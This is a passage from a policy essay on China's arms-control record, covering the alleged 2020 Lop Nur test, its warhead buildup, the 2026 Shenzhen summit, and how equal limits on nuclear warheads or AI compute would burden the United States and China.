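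Other researchers looked for signs of a test and found none. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (2026), compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They cautioned that a test could have happened elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of recordings for weak signals resembling those of known past events. The search found 30 events, mostly at hours that suggested mining and other industrial work. The only one in the official bulletin came 80 minutes after the alleged test and was too strong to be mistaken for it.

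How much a cavity can muffle a test depends on the rock. According to a 2012 US National Academies study, which Liang summarizes, the largest recorded reduction was a factor of 70, in salt, and the expected reduction in hard rock is a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test would look like one of about 6 tons in salt, or 10 to 20 tons in hard rock. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur is suitable for muffling because it lies in a salt lake, while Liang says China's tests there were in granite and other rock. Kitov adds that gas can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers missed.

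DiNanno gave no yield for the June 2020 event. By September, American officials were describing it as a 10-ton explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Liang notes that tests below 100 tons can help with warhead safety and simple low-yield designs. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest that the explosion may have been an accident, because several American safety experiments produced larger yields than intended.

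The public evidence makes a small explosion near Lop Nur plausible, but it does not show that the explosion was nuclear. American agencies may have better, unreleased evidence. As of mid-February, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the American charge of a nuclear test, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Washington also had a motive to make the charge, because a Chinese violation would help justify American testing.

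An inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including China and the United States, have not done so. Both governments therefore share responsibility for a dispute they cannot now resolve through the treaty, though they have since discussed it privately. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

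If the charge is true, China accepted a serious limit, kept it well enough for 24 years to avoid a direct accusation, and then broke it on a very small scale. That would be a real violation, but a much smaller one than the wholesale cheating that Dodge and Hochberg expect.

### What separates the acceptances from the refusals

Inspection requirements do not explain well which arms limits China has accepted. China accepted intrusive inspections for chemical weapons but refused the 1963 test ban treaty, which had none. Formal equality is not a much better explanation, because the 1963 treaty applied the same rule to everyone, and China accepted missile guidelines written by other countries.

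China's unfinished weapons work is a better guide to which limits it would accept. It refused to give up open-air nuclear tests in 1963, before it had a bomb, and agreed to stop all tests in 1996, after a hurried final series. It has not declared a halt to producing fissile material. In each case, Chinese leaders seem to have cared more about whether they could already retaliate with confidence than about whether they matched the United States.

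International pressure also mattered. By mid-1996 China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons, and its neighbors and largest aid donor were complaining. Gill and Medeiros conclude that China is much less inclined to cooperate when there is no international consensus or pressure. In 2020 there was very little consensus or pressure, and China was already worried about its ability to retaliate. Its refusal of trilateral talks was therefore typical of how it responds when it thinks its forces are inadequate and few other countries object.

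Some cases don't fit this account. China would have given up little by joining the NPT in 1968, yet it stayed out until 1992. It made the missile pledge, which bound it to rules it had not helped write, because the United States gave it something in return. In 1997 China even accepted numerical limits, in an agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states that capped troops near their shared borders. That agreement covered conventional forces, and relations with Moscow were improving at the time. Susan Thornton notes in an article for the Stimson Center that Washington and Moscow also reached their Cold War agreements during a thaw.

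Because there are only eleven cases, several explanations would fit them about equally well. Nearly all the commitments that required China to give something up also date from 1991 to 1997, when its leaders were trying to escape isolation and improve relations with Washington. China might have rejected the same offers ten years earlier or later.

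## Whether China's answer changed as its arsenal grew

Fu and his colleagues said that China could not join nuclear talks because its arsenal was so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The years since 2020 provide a more recent test of that reason. If it was sincere, China should have become more willing to talk as it built more warheads, whereas an unchanged answer would suggest that the gap was an excuse.

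### From about 300 warheads to more than 600

In 2020 Fu gave an assurance that China would not expand its arsenal "to a large extent". At the time, SIPRI estimated the Chinese stockpile at about 320 warheads. Its estimate for 2024, quoted by USAfrica, was 500, up 90 in a year. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimates about 600 for January 2025 and 620 for January 2026. The Pentagon, which estimated the stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, now says it stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and is on track to pass 1,000 by 2030, according to WDBO's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026), an Associated Press report.

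The increase of 20 warheads in 2025 was much smaller than those of the previous two years. That may not mean much, since Kristensen and Korda rely on reports, visible forces and estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium each country has made. To reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, China would need to add roughly 75 to 95 a year, about its pace in 2023 and 2024. Trump went further on 20 November 2026, saying of the Chinese, "They'll catch us within 10 years." China would need to add about 300 warheads a year, three times its fastest recent pace, to match today's American stockpile of about 3,700 by then.

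China has narrowed the gap in total warheads but remains far behind in deployed ones. The American stockpile was about twelve times the size of China's in 2020 and is now about six times. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Kristensen and Korda think China may keep up to 34 warheads with its operational forces, while New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each.

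China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though it probably doesn't yet have a missile for every launcher. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Chinese officials can still point to a large gap in warheads, but American officials can use the silo count to argue that China is no longer behind.

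Fu's assurance has not held up well. In August 2025 China's Foreign Ministry still described the arsenal as "at the minimum level required for national security", but if the minimum can double in six years, other governments could learn very little from the word about how many warheads China would build. One could defend the assurance by saying that 300 extra warheads are few beside 3,700, or that China has never promised a number. A minimum based on national security can also rise with the threat. In *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, an article for Harvard's Belfer Center, Zhang (2026) mentions one such threat, the planned American Golden Dome missile defense, which would put interceptors in space. Kristensen and Korda likewise think that China's apparent decision to keep some warheads on missiles, together with the early-warning system it is developing, is meant to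 make retaliation more certain.

### A meeting, a suspension and the old refusal

American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 for their first nuclear arms control talks in nearly five years, according to Feng's Newsweek analysis, *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (2026). China suspended the talks in 2024 because the United States had sold more weapons to Taiwan. A Chinese official said Washington had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" the consultations needed. The two countries have not held another meeting on nuclear arms control since, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

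The size of China's arsenal doesn't explain why it attended the 2023 meeting or why it later broke off the talks. It had somewhere between 410 and 500 warheads when it attended and more when it broke off the talks, citing Taiwan. China didn't ask for American cuts before attending, which suggests that its demand for cuts applied to negotiations over numbers, not to every conversation about nuclear weapons.

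In August 2025 Trump told reporters that Russia was willing to "denuclearize" and that he thought China would be too. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that it was "neither reasonable nor realistic" to expect China to join such talks, because China and the United States were "not at the same level at all". China's stockpile had nearly doubled since Fu called the same request "neither realistic nor reasonable" in August 2020. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control repeated the established position that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first.

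New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework, but Trump turned him down, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), by the Arms Control Association's executive director, Daryl Kimball, describes this sequence. In February another Chinese spokesman, Lin Jian, said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". Fu had used almost the same words in 2019.

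For six and a half years, China's public answer hardly changed while its arsenal roughly doubled. This casts doubt on China's stated reasons but doesn't disprove them. A six-to-one gap is still large, and Chinese officials never said at what ratio they would join. They had also asked Washington to extend New START first and then make drastic cuts. By February 2026 Washington had let the treaty lapse, and SIPRI expects both American and Russian deployments to grow. A government that sincerely held China's stated position would have seen the gap narrow while Washington moved further from doing what China had asked.

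International pressure helped persuade China to give up nuclear testing in 1996. Tong Zhao, the Chinese nuclear specialist, told an online briefing in March 2026 that such pressure on Beijing was declining because of Trump's aggression toward Venezuela, Iran and Greenland. He thought some governments might even begin to see China's military buildup as a useful counterweight, The Star reported.

Washington was again asking for a three-way pact without proposing much. At the same briefing, Thomas Countryman, chair of the Arms Control Association's board, said the administration did not seem to have taken any concrete steps toward one. He saw little initiative in Moscow or Beijing either, and compared the exchanges to an endless basketball game in which each side tries to score points by blaming someone else.

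### Private conversations in 2026

US officials told the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that the administration had been holding private talks with China about China's growing arsenal and the alleged test of June 2020. The Arms Control Association reported in December that these meetings took place on the margins of multilateral gatherings, and mentioned only testing as their subject. If the officials were right that the buildup also came up, China was privately discussing its arsenal while publicly refusing to negotiate over it. CNN reported in October that China had proposed reciprocal visits to the two countries' weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association.

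The five nuclear powers in the P5 process also met in New York in the week of 5 October. France, which chairs the group this year, had proposed an ambitious agenda that included ending the production of fissile material for weapons and bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force. According to the Arms Control Association, none of the five governments has publicly described the outcome.

On 15 October Trump announced that Washington was holding talks with Moscow and Beijing aimed at denuclearization, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Trump says he is talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation* (2026). Kimball wrote in December that there were still no negotiations with either country. Both statements could be true if Trump was counting the quiet conversations, which fell far short of bargaining over arsenals.

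### What the three leaders signed up to in Shenzhen

Xi received Trump and Putin at a villa in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The three had never met together before. The session lasted 80 or 90 minutes, depending on the account. Nuclear weapons were on the agenda, apparently because Trump insisted. He said beforehand that he wanted to discuss denuclearization. Beijing said the leaders would exchange views on "promoting strategic stability in major-power relations".

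The declaration they issued has a short preamble and four points, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Three points are about reforming the United Nations, producing more refined petroleum and keeping the International Criminal Court from abusing its jurisdiction. The last is two sentences about nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and commit their countries to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

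In the declaration, China agreed to a dialogue but not to any ceiling, freeze or cut. The declaration doesn't mention disarmament, even as a distant goal, and doesn't say when the dialogue will take place or who will conduct it. The half of the agenda that concerns proliferation would not cover China's own buildup.

Kimball called the result "useful but woefully insufficient". He pointed out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, when they also expressed a wish to create conditions for disarmament. The Shenzhen text leaves out that wish. He also saw nothing new in a dialogue on nuclear risks, because the P5 process has existed since 2010 without producing tangible results on arms control. He wants all five countries to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor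 to New START.

Croucher (2026) was harsher in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. He thought the three leaders' agreement would fit on an index card and probably belonged in the trash. He noted that the text names none of the wars then under way, though Trump and Putin had both raised Ukraine in the meeting.

Kimball is right about the content, but he gives too little weight to the format. In 2019 and 2020, China refused to hold talks with only the United States and Russia, and Fu objected even to the label "three largest nuclear-weapon states". In Shenzhen, Xi hosted a meeting of those three states and endorsed a nuclear dialogue among them. He told his guests that major countries "shoulder special responsibilities", which is similar to the language Chinese diplomats had long used about the United States and Russia. The P5 process, China's preferred forum in 2020, has never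 met at the level of heads of state.

Xi called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" and said that the world should eventually prohibit and destroy them all, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). This is standard Chinese policy. But the Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China engages in arms control with them.

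Xi's omission of the demand for prior cuts could be a sign of flexibility, but it could equally be good manners, since he was the host and had little to gain from lecturing two guests in a short speech. The omission did not commit him to anything, because complete abolition "over time" requires nothing of China now. If Chinese officials bring the demand back when the dialogue starts, the omission will have meant very little.

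Xi's practical requests were for regular high-level exchanges and mechanisms for communicating in a crisis. He also asked the three countries to discuss sensitive issues in advance and not to challenge one another's "red lines". *Shoulder the responsibilities of major countries and safeguard world peace* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, similarly presented the summit as a lesson in how great powers can respect each other and avoid misjudgments.

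### Trump's story about 2,000 weapons

Trump may have revealed a Chinese offer in a Fox News interview shortly before the summit. He said he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that China's reply was "okay, we'll [stop], but will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" (as transcribed by the Arms Control Association). He added that this would be hard for him to do.

If Chinese officials did say this, it would be the most important development since 2020. Fu had suggested only a cut of about 95%, down to China's level. Cutting 2,000 warheads from a U.S. stockpile of about 3,700 would be a 54% reduction. China would stop at a little over 600 warheads, and the United States would keep about 1,700, nearly three times as many. China would be saying what it wanted in return for a freeze, and its request would be close to the 50% cut that its foreign minister asked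 of the superpowers in 1982.

There are good reasons to doubt it, though. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump*, which also reports the Fox interview, quotes him as saying "If you tell me reduce your nuclear force by 2,000", which sounds like a hypothetical. After the summit, Trump told Reuters how hard it was for anyone to say "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026). Half of 4,000 is 2,000, so he may have been using a round number to illustrate a 50% cut and speaking as China in an imagined conversation.

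Trump's figures in the interview were also imprecise. He put China's arsenal at 400 to 500 weapons, well below current estimates. Neither Xinhua's long report of the summit nor the declaration mentions such a request. Trump told Reuters that Xi "agrees with me" about the concept of limiting nuclear weapons, but Xi could say that without departing from China's support for abolishing them. So the story is weak evidence of a Chinese counteroffer. American officials could easily check it by asking their Chinese counterparts in the new dialogue.

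### Why China agreed in November

Before the summit, observers doubted that China would agree to nuclear talks. It had turned down a three-way negotiation nine months earlier. The table lists China's answers alongside SIPRI's estimates of its arsenal, with a range when an answer came between two of SIPRI's January counts.

| Date | Chinese stockpile | Proposal | China's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
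| August 2020 | About 320 | Three-way arms control talks | "Neither realistic nor reasonable" |
| November 2023 | 410 to 500 | Two-way meeting on arms control | Attended |
| 2024 | 500 to 600 | Further two-way meetings | Suspended over Taiwan |
| August 2025 | 600 to 620 | Three-way "denuclearization" talks | "Neither reasonable nor realistic" |
| February 2026 | About 620 | New treaty including China | "Neither fair nor reasonable" |
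| November 2026 | 620 or more | Three-way dialogue on nuclear risks | Agreed |

A smaller gap in warheads explains this pattern poorly, because China had almost the same number when it refused in February as when it agreed in November. The growth since 2020 may have made Xi more comfortable about sitting down with the United States and Russia, since China is now much closer to having a force that could survive an attack. But he would have had that confidence in February too. If the buildup had changed China's mind about limits, the declaration would probably show some sign of it. Sean King, a consultant whom Feng interviewed before the summit, said that Beijing "wants more nukes, not fewer".

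The simplest explanation is that China's policy on limits has not changed since 2019 and that Xi was responding to a different request. In August 2025 and February 2026, China refused to negotiate over how many weapons it could have. In November it agreed to discuss risks, which Fu had said in 2020 that he was willing to do, and which China had endorsed with the other four powers in 2022. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, told Feng before the summit that the Chinese might feel "under less pressure" because the White House did not expect a deal.

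It doesn't explain why China gave up its insistence on including Britain and France. The occasion probably mattered. Xi was hosting the first meeting of the three presidents, on Chinese soil, and Feng thought that convening it would itself be a win for him. The summit would show China as an equal of the United States and Russia, and in return China only had to accept a sentence that bound it to nothing in particular. Officials negotiating in Vienna in 2020 had nothing comparable to offer. Billingslea had promised that China would be respected as a great power at the talks, but when it didn't attend, he photographed its empty chairs.

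The timing also fits an improvement in relations with Washington. Trump and Xi held their third substantial meeting of the year that same day, and Xi described relations during Trump's presidency as "generally stable and improved", according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. They planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. China had broken off the earlier talks, by contrast, when relations worsened over Taiwan. AP also noted signs of friction in Shenzhen, such as Chinese officials barring a reporter from the three-way meeting after she asked a question at the earlier one.

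Feng makes the same point more cynically, arguing that Beijing uses both the promise of dialogue and the threat to withdraw from it to win concessions. His example is a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which Congress first cleared in January and Trump had still not approved by the time of the summit. Feng also thinks Xi wants a quiet year before the Communist Party's congress in 2027, which would be a reason to keep the talks going whatever they produce.

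While the Taiwan arms package remains on hold, it is hard to tell whether China is talking because relations have improved or as a bargaining tactic. If Trump approves the package and China suspends the new dialogue, as it suspended the last one, its participation will have depended far more on Taiwan than on the number of its warheads.

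## What equal limits would cost each side in warheads and in AI

In 2020 the United States had about 18 warheads for every Chinese one, and China gave that gap as its main reason for refusing to negotiate. China is at least as far behind in making AI chips as it was in warheads, but it is less far behind in the computing power it already has and only months behind in the quality of its models. An offer of equal limits could therefore disadvantage China greatly or hardly at all, depending on what it limits.

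### How far behind China is

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That ratio of about seven to one is probably growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. It also says China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but that many of them are weak. A treaty that counted chips instead of measuring their performance would make China look nearly twice as strong.

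Counting by owner gives China a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and puts China's compute at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s (the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), roughly an eighth of the world total. More than a third of China's compute is rented, much of it in Southeast Asia, and about a sixth is smuggled. ChinaTalk considers its estimate accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

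The gap in chip production is much wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are far less powerful, so its output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, roughly 25 times as much. McGuire's lower figure for China, about 2%, compares it with all American firms, including others that design their own chips, such as Google.

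China's largest data centers are small by American standards. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of the cooling units to work out how much computing equipment the site could cool, and Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Amanda Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has three of the 60 or so largest sites running or under construction.

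In May 2026, McGuire put Chinese models eight months behind American ones. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures and often cheaper.

The compute gap can also be measured in months. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total compute grows at a similar rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute is a little over two years behind, which makes China's lag in compute about three times its lag in models.

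China does best with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also describes growing adoption of open models that need little compute. Despite this wide use, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

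### Why the models are closer than the chips

American export controls explain much of the gap in chips. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. As a result, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The controls also restrict high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. The supply of this memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI thinks its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

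But a laboratory does not need most of its country's compute to train a good model. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories. Much of the American advantage therefore lies in chips that no leading laboratory is using.

Statements from Anthropic suggest that training a frontier model can take relatively little compute. Co-founder Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of these models advanced the frontier and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

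China can do a training run of that size at home. Suppose each H100-equivalent can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves a third of that. Horinger's 81,000 would then complete 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks, or about three months at the lowest estimate for the site. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the run would probably take longer. Laboratories also need compute for experiments before the final run, so the American companies' larger supply still helps them.

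Chinese companies have other ways to keep up. They rent American chips abroad, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. American security agencies also accuse Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. China's Commerce Ministry calls the accusation groundless and says many AI companies use the technique.

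### Four limits on the arsenals of 2020

The United States had about 5,800 warheads in 2020, counting retired ones, and China about 320. The table applies four possible limits to those numbers. Washington never formally offered China any of them, and the ceiling of 1,000 is only an example.

| Limit | US warheads | Chinese warheads | US cut | Chinese cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze | 5,800 | 320 | 0 | 0 |
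| Halving | 2,900 | 160 | 2,900 | 160 |
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 | 4,800 | 0 |
| US cut to China's level | 320 | 320 | 5,480 | 0 |

A freeze would have prevented China from building the 300 or so warheads it has added since, and made the 18-to-one ratio permanent, even though neither country would have had to scrap anything.

Halving both arsenals would have taken 18 times as many warheads from the United States as from China, yet China would probably have minded more. If a surprise attack destroyed nine-tenths of its arsenal, China would have had 32 warheads left to retaliate with before the cut but only 16 after it, which missile defenses might stop. After the same cut and a similar attack, the United States would still have had 290.

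An equal ceiling of 1,000 would have reversed the burden, requiring the United States to scrap more than four-fifths of its warheads while allowing China to triple its own. The Pentagon projected that China would not reach that limit until about 2030. The last row shows Fu's "Chinese level", which would have required a 94% American cut. In return, he offered only to join talks, not to stay at 320 warheads.

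### The same limits applied to AI

On the same scale, with American compute set at 100, China has about 14, based on Epoch's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China. Counting compute by owner would lower China's figure to about 7, and counting rented and smuggled chips would raise it to 16 or more, so the two governments would have a lot to settle about how to count compute before they could negotiate the limit itself.

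| Limit | US compute | Chinese compute | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze on total compute | 100 | 14 | Both, but the American lead stays |
| Cut by half | 50 | 7 | Both, in proportion |
| Equal ceiling of 50 | 50 | Up to 50 | The United States at once, China much later |
| Cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run | 100 | 14 | Whoever trains the largest models, at present mostly American companies |
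| Rule of conduct | 100 | 14 | Whoever wants to do what it forbids |

**A freeze** on compute would affect China differently from a nuclear freeze, because China was catching up in warheads but seems to be falling further behind in compute. If the United States doubled its compute from 100 to 200 while China added 4 points to its 14, roughly Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, China's compute would fall from 14% of the American total to 9%. Imports, smuggling and rented chips would slow that decline, since they have supplied about two-thirds of China's compute by ChinaTalk's count. Even so, a freeze might leave China better placed in 2028 than no agreement would.

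Beijing would probably refuse it anyway, because a freeze would lock in the American lead. Better algorithms would also go on improving the models.

**A proportional cut** would keep the same ratio but hurt China less than halving its arsenal would have. Half of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is 1.4 million, about 17 times what Horinger has. China could still train large models, and the cut would mainly reduce experiments and everyday use of AI by businesses and the public. That could still matter a lot to Beijing. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities. If he is right, they may care less about having the most advanced model than about having enough chips to use AI widely.

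Open-weight models complicate any national compute total. When an American data center runs a Chinese model, the compute counts as American, so a cap on China's own chips would not cap the use of its models.

An equal ceiling of 50 would favor China on paper, allowing it to more than triple its compute while the United States shut down half of its own. But China cannot get enough AI chips by itself to reach that ceiling while the export controls last, whereas in 2020 it could have built enough warheads by itself to reach an equal nuclear ceiling. A ceiling at the Chinese level would require the United States to shut down 86% of its compute, which no American government is likely to consider.

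**A cap on each training run** comes closest to treating both countries equally, because both can already train models with 10²⁶ operations. It would also require both to give up the least. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have complied, though its largest may have exceeded the limit. Chinese companies would have room to grow if their runs are smaller, and the United States would keep all its chips.

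A limit that requires so little of each side may not achieve much, though. McCandlish argues that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some very capable models, and since June Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ instead. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls the Anthropic figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A treaty cap of 10²⁵ would restrict both countries' leading developers much more tightly. Horinger could complete a run of that size in four or five days, so China's smaller supply of chips would hardly matter.

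One alternative is to limit what a model can do instead of what it took to make. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a certain level until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Pachocki had companies in mind, but a similar limit between governments would stop American companies first. On McGuire's estimate, they would reach it about eight months before Chinese companies and then have to wait while their rivals caught up. The United States would therefore find such a limit hard to sign, while China could do so easily.

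A rule of conduct would not change either country's total, but it could require one to give up more than the other. Neither side gave up much by making the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons. The country with the better hacking models, probably the United States, would give up more under a ban on using AI to break into power grids. A ban on releasing the most capable models openly would mainly restrict China.

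### Export controls as China's price

The United States already restricts China's AI development through export controls, without China's consent. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes the purpose of the controls as preventing adversaries from developing advanced AI. If the United States offered mutual limits, it would therefore be asking China to accept a second restriction while the first stayed in place. The 2020 nuclear proposal involved no comparable restriction, because China made its own warheads and the United States was not withholding plutonium that China could request in return for signing.

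Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expressed the Chinese objection this way: if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Beijing's obvious response is to ask for looser controls in exchange for its agreement. The Silkworm missile deal of the late 1980s is a partial precedent, but the technology that Washington released then had little to do with the missiles. In an AI deal, the United States would be giving China more of the technology it wanted to limit.

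A transfer of chips could greatly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100 on this scale, so three million would roughly double the total ChinaTalk counted. If American compute stayed the same, China would rise from 14 to nearly 30 on the index.

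That is the main American reason for refusing. The same analysis warns that the chips would help Chinese laboratories close the gap with American models and let China build data centers around the world that compete with American ones. McGuire adds that a smaller gap would make it easier for China to threaten the United States with Chinese AI, and that Washington and Moscow never helped each other's nuclear programs. China could also break a safety promise at any time, and the United States could not then take back the chips.

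American policy has not consistently followed this argument. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China, and a rule the next month let officials license them case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that up to a million chips could go to China under the rule. Trump's decision gave away part of what Washington might have offered in exchange for an AI agreement. Policy has since tightened. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, describe new American restrictions and say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China regardless. That is about five times the power capacity of the Horinger site.

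China has not rushed to buy the chips it could get, either. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in late November because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Beijing may be protecting Huawei's market, or it may not want its companies to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Either way, an offer of more H200s might win fewer concessions than American officials expect. China could ask instead for lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, which would let it make better chips itself. Washington would be even less willing to sell those, because they would permanently weaken its control over China's chip supply.

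Rented chips would be easier for Washington to concede. Chinese companies could use them in data centers outside China, and the United States could end their access if Beijing broke the agreement, so the American objection that chips cannot be taken back would not apply. However, McGuire regards such rentals as a loophole to close, and Beijing might dislike depending on the United States for access.

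## Whether inspection would block an agreement

A government that accepts a limit usually has to let its rival check its compliance, and the rival may learn other things from the checks. In November 2020 Fu cited this kind of danger to explain why China keeps the size of its arsenal secret. If he was right, China might refuse inspections even under a limit it considered fair.

### Why a small arsenal depends on secrecy

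Fu told the EU conference that transparency has two parts, doctrine and numbers. He called China "extremely transparent" about doctrine because of its no-first-use policy and its promise to keep only a minimum deterrent. A month earlier he had told a Russian newspaper that these promises made China's intentions more predictable, according to *Fu Cong* (2020), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. But he said China could not be open about numbers while it faced a rival that had 6,000 warheads, was deploying missile defenses around China, and was talking of placing intermediate-range missiles there too. Publishing figures, he said, would "undermine China's strategic capability".

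A country that promises not to strike first needs some of its weapons to survive an enemy's first strike. If an attacker had destroyed 200 Chinese warheads in 2020, almost none would have remained by the Pentagon's estimate, but about 120 by SIPRI's. That uncertainty helped deter an attack. The United States had so many warheads that it could reveal their number without much risk.

Billingslea wanted strong verification that covered every warhead. China probably stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, so inspectors would have had to enter the storage sites, where they would have learned where to aim as well as how many warheads there were. According to Reif and Bugos, Billingslea told China on Twitter that great-power status required "Great Power responsibility". He was demanding stricter inspections than New START's, which had stopped that March because of the pandemic.

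His suspicion had some basis, though. Secrecy can hide a buildup as well as protect a small force, and China's stockpile has roughly doubled since Fu said it would not grow much. A larger arsenal should need less secrecy, but the Shenzhen declaration contained no promise of figures or inspections.

### How much openness both sides can accept

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the American political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general theory of why countries so seldom agree to stop arms races that are very costly to both sides. Thorough enough inspections could catch nearly any cheating, so fear of cheating is only part of the explanation. They argue that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected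 country can safely allow, there is no deal.

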